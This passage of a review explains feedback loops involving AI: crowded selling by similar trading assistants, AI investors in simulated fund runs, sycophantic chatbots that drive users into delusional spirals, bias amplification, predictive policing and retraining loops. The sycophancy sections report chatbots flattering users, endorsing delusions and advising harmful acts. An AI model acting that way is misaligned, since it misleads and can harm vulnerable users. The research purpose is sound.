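Kohli tested each remedy in pairs of runs with the same clients, views and underlying price changes, so that only the remedy differed.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on tail losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Large random noise in each assistant's views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
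| A limit on assistants' share of daily trading | −35% (±4) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Noise made matters worse because the assistants kept trading on it. They turned over their portfolios more than 11 times a year, and clients lost the equivalent of 226 basis points a year.

The three successful measures spread out the assistants' actions without changing their judgments. With varied settings, a rise in volatility that makes one client's assistant sell today may not affect another's until next week. Once the assistants' combined orders reach 20% of daily volume, the trading limit caps them at 10%. The limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures, because the selling was already less bunched. The combination had no measurable cost to clients.

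The best measure depends on the rule that causes the selling. Varying the settings across assistants cut tail losses by 65% when every assistant used a volatility target, but had no clear effect when every assistant used a drawdown rule. Drawdown rules trigger large sales all at once, and spreading those trades over several days helped more.

Rules of this kind have contributed to a crash before. An investor with £100,000 who never wants to have less than £80,000 might keep three times the difference, £60,000, in shares. If shares fall 10%, the holding is worth £54,000 and the total is £94,000. The difference is now £14,000, so the rule allows only £42,000 in shares, and the investor must sell £12,000 worth into a falling market. Before the US crash of October 1987, large institutions used formulas like this, known as portfolio insurance, to cover $60–90 billion of shares. A handful of institutions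 accounted for a large part of the selling.

For rules that sell in proportion to losses, Kohli derives the loop gain

κ = πεαλ/D

where α is the share of the market that assistants manage, π is the fraction of that money under the rule, ε is how much the rule sells per unit of price change, and λ/D is how far each unit sold moves the price. Setting κ to 1 gives a critical share, α* = D/(πελ), above which a fall would feed itself without limit. If a market's critical share were 20%, for example, assistants with 10% of it would double any outside fall, since 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

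The simulated market stayed far below that point, partly because, under the square-root rule, the gain falls as selling grows. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which prices responded in full proportion to orders, every assistant had a risk rule, and assistants managed 20% of the market. The estimated gain was still only 0.06, enough to enlarge a disturbance by about 6%. This estimate may miss part of the loop, because it counts only selling that follows a fall, while a volatility target also triggers selling after a sharp rise. Still, most of the damage in the model seems to come from many assistants selling at once, and feedback adds a little.

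That could change if other traders withdrew in a crisis. When Kohli assumed that they withdrew strongly as volatility rose, the assistants' effect on prices grew without bound in one of three simulated markets. With the combined safeguards, all three remained stable.

Several of the simulation's assumptions could fail in a real market. The simulated assistants follow fixed rules and are not language models. Other investors appear only as a formula for how prices respond to orders, whereas real investors might soften the fall by buying the shares cheaply or deepen it by selling ahead of the assistants. The assistants' share of the market is a guess. Kohli cites a survey of 938 US investors in which 22% used AI to help with portfolio decisions, but that figure doesn't measure how much money followed the advice. The benefit of the combined safeguards stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative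 assumptions. This is reassuring about the particular numbers chosen, but less so about the basic design, because all 14 shared it.

### The logic of a run

In Kohli's model no assistant tries to guess what the others will do. Runs depend on exactly that kind of guess. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank (ECB), studied runs in a simulated investment fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 may take their money out early. An investor who redeems gets 1 immediately. To pay that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because a hurried sale fetches a poor price, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

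2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

When θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, compared with 1 for redeeming. If the other 29 investors all redeem, staying pays only 0.79. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so an investor who expects fewer should stay and one who expects more should redeem. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects calm, everyone stays and earns 1.20. If everyone expects a run, all 30 redeem and get 1 each.

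Expectations about what others will do matter only when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, redeeming is best even if everyone else stays, and above it, staying is best even if everyone else leaves. Within the range, a rumour could move the fund from one outcome to the other without any change in its investments.

Each round of a run can happen as fast as investors can revise their expectations and act on them. Danielsson (2024), in work with Andreas Uthemann, used a game-theoretic model to study how AI affects this process. In the model, AI's speed, its reliance on common data and the incentive to do what others do made crises faster and more severe. The result is theoretical and assumes that AI systems respond to one another much as rational investors would.

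### How AI investors behaved in the fund

Anand and colleagues tested that assumption by replacing the 30 investors with two kinds of AI system. One was Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error, and the other was DeepSeek's language model R1, which reasons through a written description of the problem. Both behaved as theory predicts when the fund was very weak or very strong. In between, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at θ ≈ 0.56. Above that point, redeeming is no longer the better choice for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay.

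The researchers then added default risk by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, while keeping the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed together even when the fund was strong enough that staying would have paid more whatever the others did. They began to stay only at around θ = 0.85, and even that looked unstable with longer training. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an ECB bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), presents this over-redemption as its main result on Q-learning. The result applies to funds that can default, since the same algorithms did not over-redeem in a strong fund without that risk.

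The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A Q-learning investor keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and updates it after every trial:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, against 1 for redeeming. Suppose the estimate for staying has correctly reached 1.6. Each default pays zero and cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the value of redeeming. The chance of five in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but a long enough series of trials will produce such a streak. The investor then redeems, gets 1 every time and stops collecting evidence about staying. Occasional experiments could correct the mistake, but the algorithm makes fewer of them over time. Every investor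 who leaves also lowers the payoff for those who stay.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff again unchanged, the investors no longer redeemed from a strong fund. When the algorithm gave more weight to recent payoffs, the collapse came sooner.

The investors move together because they have the same learning rule and have lost money in the same defaults. This is not a run in the strict sense, because a Q-learning investor forms no expectation about the others, and in a strong fund no such expectation would justify leaving. Reassuring the investors about one another's intentions would therefore do nothing, but smaller losses or more experimentation would help.

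The language-model investors instead split at intermediate strengths, some redeeming and some staying, although all 30 ran on the same model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues analysed their written reasoning at θ = 0.55, where the break-even point is 13.3 redemptions. The investors calculated this almost exactly, with an average of 13.6, but made different assumptions about what the others would do. Those that assumed the others would choose the outcome best for everyone stayed, while those that treated the others' choices as a coin toss, or prepared for the worst, redeemed.

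This result qualifies the effective number. Kohli treats clients of the same provider as sharing everything except their personal circumstances, but here one model gave different answers to the same question. It did so only in the range where theory allows two answers. Outside that range, all 30 investors made the same choice. A shared model may therefore produce very high correlation in most situations and much less in finely balanced ones.

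### Private information

Anand and colleagues next hid the true value of θ and gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate reading. In theory, the inaccurate readings settle what everyone should do, even though they ought to make coordination harder. Suppose investors redeem only if their reading falls below some cutoff. An investor whose reading is at the cutoff can't tell whether most others have higher or lower readings, so to that investor every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 is equally likely. Only one cutoff makes that investor indifferent between redeeming and staying, and for this fund it is about 0.57.

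The language-model investors followed this logic closely. In the working paper's example, with θ = 0.55 and readings off by up to 0.05, all 30 reasoned that the others would use a cutoff, and 16 redeemed while 14 stayed. Anand and colleagues nevertheless write in the bulletin that private readings lead language models to take the same action. Because of the readings, the investors shared a rule, which made the overall result predictable, but investors with different readings still acted differently.

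The bulletin also describes Q-learning investors as unresponsive to private readings, but here too the working paper's results are more complicated. Without default risk, noisy readings made these investors redeem more than theory predicts. They settled into a pattern where some left and others stayed, and Anand and colleagues conclude that even small differences in information can prevent herding. A little disagreement may therefore protect a fund from a full run while causing a small but steady number of needless redemptions.

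It is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial assistants. The language-model investors made a single decision, could not observe one another, and all ran on the same model. Fewer of them chose the option equivalent to redeeming when the researchers removed every reference to funds and money from the task. Real assistants would also read the news and see other people's withdrawals as they happened, which could give them a common reason to stay or to leave.

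### Crowding in actual markets

Financial supervisors, including the Bank of England in an April 2025 report, have said that AI could threaten financial stability through herding and concentration. There is little evidence that it already does so.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports a 42% rise in similarity between professional investors' portfolios from 2013 to 2024, but the portfolios were simulated. Meng and Chen generated them to match the statistical properties of the share holdings that large US investors must disclose each quarter. The Straits Times presents growing similarity as an observed trend in institutional holdings. The paper's widely quoted estimate that a profitable trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI, also comes from a model. Even a measured rise in similarity would not show that AI caused it,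 since crowded trades in technology shares were common in the US long before.

A companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026), reports an analysis of the disclosures themselves, covering 99.5 million holdings. It puts the correlation between AI investors' signals at about 0.60, which would give an effective number of 1.7. Among investors who relied on human judgement, returns were 41% more spread out in periods of market stress than in calm ones. Among AI investors the difference was only 8%, too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with AI investors making the same mistakes in good times and bad, but the data are quarterly and include few crises. It is also unclear how reliable the figures are, because the paper on simulated portfolios, dated seven weeks later, still lists direct analysis of the complete holdings as future work.

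From these estimates, Meng and Chen calculate that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. They use 1/(1 − r) with r between 0.15 and 0.35, the same formula as for the total effect of a loop. In their model, r is zero if AI predictions don't influence what they predict, however similar the predictions are. Similar predictions then make prices more volatile, but no loop amplifies losses. This agrees with Kohli's simulation, where acting alike caused most of its harm without much feedback.

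AI traders can also learn to move together without starting from a shared view or rule. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises simulations by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Several trading algorithms receive information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error, with some ability to plan ahead. Other investors follow trends, buying after the price rises and selling after it falls. When good news arrives, the algorithms buy heavily and push the price above what the news justifies. The trend followers then buy, and the algorithms sell to them at a profit as the price falls back. The algorithms coordinate without exchanging messages.

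Trend followers create the positive feedback here, and the algorithms learn to exploit it. Household assistants could lose money to these algorithms. In research that Kohli cites, language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as people's did, and an assistant that acts on such forecasts is a trend follower. Many similar assistants would be an especially attractive target, because a speculator who can predict one can also predict the others.

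Goldstein argues that results like these should carry over to real markets, since an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This avoids one problem with experiments on people, who may behave differently when researchers are watching. But the researchers also decided how the trend followers behave and which other traders are present. Real markets contain investors who bet against bubbles, and the scheme works only if those investors lack the money to stop it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025) includes such investors but assumes limits on how much they can trade.

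Studies also disagree about whether language models would follow trends strongly enough to create bubbles. Ouyang and Sui (2026) placed them in a simulated auction market and found that they expected recent price changes to continue. The markets reproduced several patterns from classic experiments with people, such as an excess of buy orders predicting higher prices later. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found instead that, in another well-known trading experiment, language models kept prices close to the asset's true value and produced only slight bubbles, where human traders regularly produced large ones. Some of those markets consisted entirely of copies of a single model, so a shared model is evidently not enough to cause a bubble. If the copies share sound judgement, they will together hold the price near the asset's true value.

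## Loops between one person and an assistant

A feedback loop needs only one person and one assistant. Suppose an office worker tells her assistant that a colleague left her off an email, perhaps on purpose. The assistant replies that exclusion hurts and that she should trust her instincts. Slightly more confident, she writes back that the colleague is shutting her out, and adds two earlier incidents that had seemed unimportant at the time. The assistant's next reply is firmer too, because it is responding to a firmer claim supported by three incidents. If it had asked who else was missing from the email, she might have remembered that half the team was, and her next message would have been milder.

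This loop has three steps. The person's statement shapes the assistant's reply, the reply changes what the person believes or how confidently they believe it, and their next statement conveys that change to the assistant. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps. Evidence on the whole loop comes mainly from simulations and from the chat logs of people who came to harm.

### When agreement passes for evidence

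Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated the whole loop to study the effect of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. The simulated person starts undecided between a true view and a false one. In each round she states one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot has two pieces of information, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view she just stated, even if it is made up. She assumes every reply is impartial and revises her confidence by the rules of probability.

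Each reply therefore multiplies the odds she gives to the view it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If she keeps stating the false view and the chatbot keeps agreeing, her confidence in it rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77%, and passes 99% after 12 replies. Her growing confidence also makes her more likely to state the view again.

These settings imply a threshold. If a share π of replies are sycophantic and her confidence in the false view is p, the next reply supports that view with probability πp + 0.4(1 − π). This is more than one half when

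p > 0.4 + 0.1/π

Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π at 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025. When π is 60%, the threshold is 57% confidence. On average, the replies lead her towards the truth if her confidence is below that threshold and away from it if her confidence is above. A single misleading reply at the start raises her confidence to 60%, which is over the threshold.

In the simulations, the share of people who became 99% sure of the false view within 100 rounds rose from almost none with an impartial chatbot to half with one that was always sycophantic. Another simulated chatbot made up claims at random, whatever the person had said. It misled fewer people because its errors did not follow their opinions.

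Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true information still misled some people by choosing which facts to mention. Warning people about sycophancy worked best against extremely sycophantic chatbots, which they soon learned to distrust, and less well against moderate ones. Selected facts misled the warned people more than invented ones did, because the selection was harder to detect. Since the simulated people reason perfectly, the model shows that the loop can occur without careless thinking, but not how often it occurs among real people.

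### A bias that grew on its way through a network

An assistant that learned from people's behaviour can also pass their biases back to them. Glickman and Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In the first experiment, 50 people each viewed 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose that answer 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65.3% of new arrays as more sad.

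Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of arrays more sad. With the network, the figure averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's, so people had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

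The network amplified the bias because it learned from noisy answers. People classified only 63% of the arrays correctly, so the faces were a weak guide to the answers. A network trained to predict such answers can improve its score by favouring the more common one. In the extreme case, the answers are random except that 53% are "sad". A network that always predicts "sad" is then right 53% of the time, and no other rule does better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, it classified every array as sad. When they trained one on accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

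People who took the network's place did not amplify the bias. A second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new arrays and chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not clearly different from the first group's 53.1%. The researchers passed these answers on to a further group, and also tested the effect of misleading people about the source.

| Actual source of the answers | Source people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
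|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

The "AI" label most clearly affected how readily people deferred to the answers. The bias they learned depended on both the label and the content of the answers.

Measured as the distance from 50%, the bias was 3.1 percentage points in the first group, 15.3 in the network and 11.4 in the final group's last block. The network multiplied the first group's bias by about 5, and the final group adopted about three-quarters of the network's bias. The gain over this one pass, which is the final group's bias divided by the first group's, was therefore 3.7. It falls to about 2 if the final group's average is used instead of its last block.

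Neither figure can be extrapolated to further passes. A second pass at a gain of 3.7 would bring the bias to 42 points, and a third would take it past the maximum of 50. More importantly, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the final group's answers, so they did not test a closed loop. A second network might amplify the bias more or less than the first, depending on how noisy those answers were. People also tended to correct themselves when working alone. The first group chose "more sad" 56.7% of the time in its first block and 51.9% after that. Time away from the network might therefore reduce the gain, but the researchers did not test how long the learned bias lasted.

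In a later experiment in the series, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

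### Assistants that take the user's side

A sycophantic assistant can reinforce a user's bias about a subject without having one itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the time of GPT-4o and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

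Three experiments with 2,405 US participants measured the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or to disapprove of it. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people with the disapproving one. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read one reply about an imagined dilemma. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

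Participants nevertheless rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Each return repeats the loop, and developers who train models on user approval may make the next version even more flattering.

These experiments have no neutral comparison, because people often read neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproving replies making people less sure of themselves. The researchers also did not track how people's views changed from round to round, so the results show that flattery pushes people in one direction but not that the effect grows.

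Unlike in the faces experiment, believing that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no clear difference to people's judgements, although they trusted the supposed person more. This may be because people expect AI to be better than they are at averaging faces but not at settling quarrels.

### Conversations that escalate

The most worrying evidence comes from people whose beliefs became more extreme over weeks of conversation. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 similar cases.

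*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by their chatbot use, according to them or their families. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send and receive them.

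*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop itself in what appear to be largely the same logs. The researchers labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each such message raises the odds of others for a while. The model predicted the messages better when it included the chatbot's influence on the person, as expected if there is a loop. The person's influence on the chatbot was strong at first but halved in less than half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the person began weaker and lasted longer.

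The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence took 2.5 turns to fall by half and, on average, roughly tripled the odds that a message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so its past mistakes become part of its input. Starting a new conversation should remove that input, but users can put it back. One person in Moore and colleagues' study repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to restore the chatbot's personality.

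Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that some messages predict others, not that they cause them. If a conversation turns to a mystical subject and stays there, both sides may endorse delusions for a while even if neither influences the other. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with those spirals.

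These studies don't show how common such conversations are, because the people in them came forward after being harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Some users in the first group would have been ill anyway, and with conditions this rare, even a good detector may flag more healthy people than ill ones.

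In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This rate is per conversation and measures potential rather than harm, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figures. Even small rates can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, 0.07% of which is about 560,000. They also found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received more approval from users than the average conversation.

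Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, suggest that vulnerable users, affirming replies and longer use may form a wider loop. They caution that researchers have not established that chatbots directly caused the suicides and other serious harms described in published reports.

### Conversations that correct beliefs

The same influence can improve people's judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms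 had equally strong effects, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

Conversation can also weaken firmly held beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory, most of whom discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. Earlier work had found that such conversations reduce belief substantially, and the researchers removed one feature at a time to find out why. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the model to persuade without facts or arguments. A single tailored message also worked, so this kind of correction does not need a loop.

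A model that argues with facts can also strengthen false beliefs, however, since it can invent the facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a model to argue for or against it. On a scale of 0 to 100, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, and the standard version had similar effects. When the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by just 4.6. Belief rose even though only 5.9% of the model's claims were clearly false, which is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' finding that selected truths can mislead. In the experiment without safeguards, a second conversation that corrected the false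 claims brought belief below its starting level.

### What decides the direction

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose which side the assistant would take. In ordinary use, the side it takes may depend on what the user says, and this largely decides whether the loop corrects an error or reinforces it. Let e be the person's error, meaning the gap between their belief and the truth. Suppose the reply expresses a view whose error is s times as large, and the person moves a fraction w of the way towards it. The person's new error is then

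(1 − w)e + wse = [1 − w(1 − s)]e

The part in square brackets is the loop gain. If the assistant relies on accurate evidence and ignores the person's opinion, s is 0, and each exchange removes a fraction w of the error. If it repeats the person's opinion, s is 1 and the error stays the same. The error grows only if s is above 1, meaning the reply exaggerates the person's view.

Agreement alone was enough to cause spirals in Chandra and colleagues' model. The simulated people treated each agreeing reply as new evidence, though it partly repeated what they had just said. They were counting their own opinions twice, which has the same effect as exaggeration. The risk of a spiral therefore depends on whether the assistant draws on accurate evidence that is independent of the user's opinion, and whether the user can tell that evidence from a repetition of their own view.

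Trust, represented by w, affects only how fast the person's error grows or shrinks. With more trust, a good assistant corrects errors faster and an exaggerating one increases them faster. An assistant may also have a bias of its own, as the network did with the faces. If the assistant's error is always 0.8 times the person's error plus 2 points, the person's error settles at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points, however much the person trusts it.

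With s = 1.2 and w = 0.3, the gain is 1.06, and the error doubles in about 12 exchanges. But people also learn from friends, news and direct experience. If these sources remove a tenth of the error between exchanges, the gain falls to about 0.95 and the error shrinks. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a slightly flattering assistant could be harmless to someone with many other sources and dangerous to someone with almost none.

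## Models retrained on behaviour they have influenced

A conversation adds to the text an assistant responds to, but it doesn't change the trained model. Developers change the model when they train the next version, often partly on records of how people used the last one. If the last version influenced what those people did, some of that influence enters the new version's training data. Each cycle of this retraining loop may take weeks or months, but the result reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who never used the old one.

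### Predictive policing

Researchers studied loops of this kind before chatbots were common. Predictive policing systems use crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police send patrols there. The crimes those patrols record feed into the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the next patrol goes.

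Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, and the system starts with one crime record from each. Each day it sends one patrol, choosing each district with probability equal to its share of the records, and the patrol always finds and records one crime. North's chance of getting the first patrol is ½. If it does, it then has two of the three records, so its chance of getting the second patrol is ⅔. If it gets that one too, its chance of getting the third is ¾. The probability that North gets all three patrols is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼, twice what it would be if each day were a fair coin toss.

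The split of patrols between the districts eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. That district will also have more recorded crime, which will seem to justify the extra patrols. A longer history makes the outcome less random but preserves any imbalance already in it. If North starts with 30 records and South with 10, because police used to patrol North more heavily, North will on average keep 75% of the patrols indefinitely.

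The loop gain for an imbalance is therefore exactly 1 when the crime rates are equal. If they differ even slightly, the gain is above 1 and the district with more crime eventually gets almost every patrol. This can take a very long time. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South, the number of records from South must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of North's records to South's to halve.

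Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by discarding some of the records. The system keeps the record of each crime a patrol finds with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. If North gets 75% of the patrols, the system keeps a quarter of North's new records and three-quarters of South's. With equal crime, both districts then gain records at the same rate, and patrols drift back towards an even split. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the split settles at about 48% to 52%. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the patrols go, so they also weaken the loop, but in the model they don't remove it. The evidence comes from mathematical analysis and simulations, one of which is based on data from Oakland, California.

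### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a streaming service predicts whether each viewer will pick an action film or a comedy. Left alone, action fans would pick the action film 60% of the time and comedy fans 40%, so each group is 10 points from an even split. The service promotes whichever film it expects the viewer to pick, and each point of predicted difference adds 0.3 points to the actual one. The first model, trained on choices that nobody influenced, predicts a difference of 10 points. Under that model, viewers' choices differ by 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 points, which is what the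 second model learns. The third learns 13.9, and the sequence settles at

10/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3

This is the total effect of a steady push when the loop gain is 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic in a coin-flip example.

Real models have many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

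Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far people's behaviour shifts for each unit of change in the model. β is how much a shift in the data changes the direction and strength with which training pushes the parameters. γ is how tightly the data constrain the parameters, measured by how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its lowest point.

The condition comes from tracing a change around the loop. If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the training gradient by at most εβ. The next model can then move by at most εβ/γ, so this is an upper limit on the loop gain. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out, the distance from the stable model after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance.

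If the limit is 1 or more, retraining may or may not settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road because a model predicts a jam there. Retraining then alternates between the two forecasts indefinitely. The theory also assumes that the model's error has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not generally true of the neural networks behind AI assistants. For these networks, the condition indicates what strengthens the loop but does not guarantee that retraining will settle.

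A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. In the film example, the stable model correctly predicts a difference of 14.3 points, but only because it helped create that difference. A model that predicted 25 points would have a smaller average squared error, even though the actual difference would be only 17.5. Its promotions would strengthen viewers' leanings, and viewers with strong leanings are easier to predict. A service designed only for accuracy would have a reason to make its customers more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, measured by its error on the behaviour it brings about.

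Data that the model can't influence reduce the gain. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data comes from such sources, the upper limit on the gain falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. For example, if the limit would otherwise be 1.5, more than a third of the data must come from these sources to guarantee that retraining settles.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to beliefs. They propose that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from users who now hold them more confidently. This loop could eventually leave a whole population stuck with a false belief.

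In the mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. The people don't talk to one another, but each repeatedly makes an imperfect measurement, combines it with the AI's belief, and tells the AI the result. A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to another's stated belief. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂. A participant who gives another a weight of 0.1 treats the other's evidence as a tenth as strong as claimed.

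People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it includes their own. Suppose N = 101, both weights are 0.1, and each of the 100 people has one unit of evidence. The AI counts a tenth of a unit from each person, for a total of 10. Each person then adds a tenth of the AI's total, which is one unit, to the one they already had. Everyone is now twice as sure, although the group as a whole has no new evidence, and the AI will count the extra evidence again.

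The gain for one round trip is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which here is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the threshold value. (The spectral radius of the trust matrix is the square root of the gain, because a round trip takes two steps.) Below the threshold, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. Above it, the echoes of the earliest measurements grow by a constant factor on each trip, while new measurements add only a constant amount, so the early errors dominate and people become ever more certain of them. Beliefs converged on the true value in 15 simulations with a gain of 0.9, and on a false value in every simulation with a gain of 1.1.

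The result shows that the belief will miss the exact value, but not by how much. Independent errors partly cancel in a large group, so the group could lock in a belief that is nearly right. The danger is greater when everyone starts with the same mistake.

The threshold is also probably harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough, but this assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight however many others it learns from. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend not to weigh others this way, since a poll of 5 million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI simply averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the gain would equal λ₂ for any number of users, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

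A user who realises that an AI learned an opinion from people like them may also give that opinion less weight. If everyone in the 101-participant example halved their trust in the AI, the gain would fall to 0.5. It is uncertain how often people would do this, because Glickman and Sharot found that people deferred more to an answer when they believed it came from an AI.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that AI models can also learn from sources other than people's opinions. A model might learn from experiments, for example, or by checking whether its code runs. In the trust-matrix model, however, a steady supply of outside evidence is not enough once the gain is above 1, because the echoes grow faster than the evidence accumulates. The outside evidence has to take some of the weight the AI gives to its users, as it does in *Partially Performative Prediction*.

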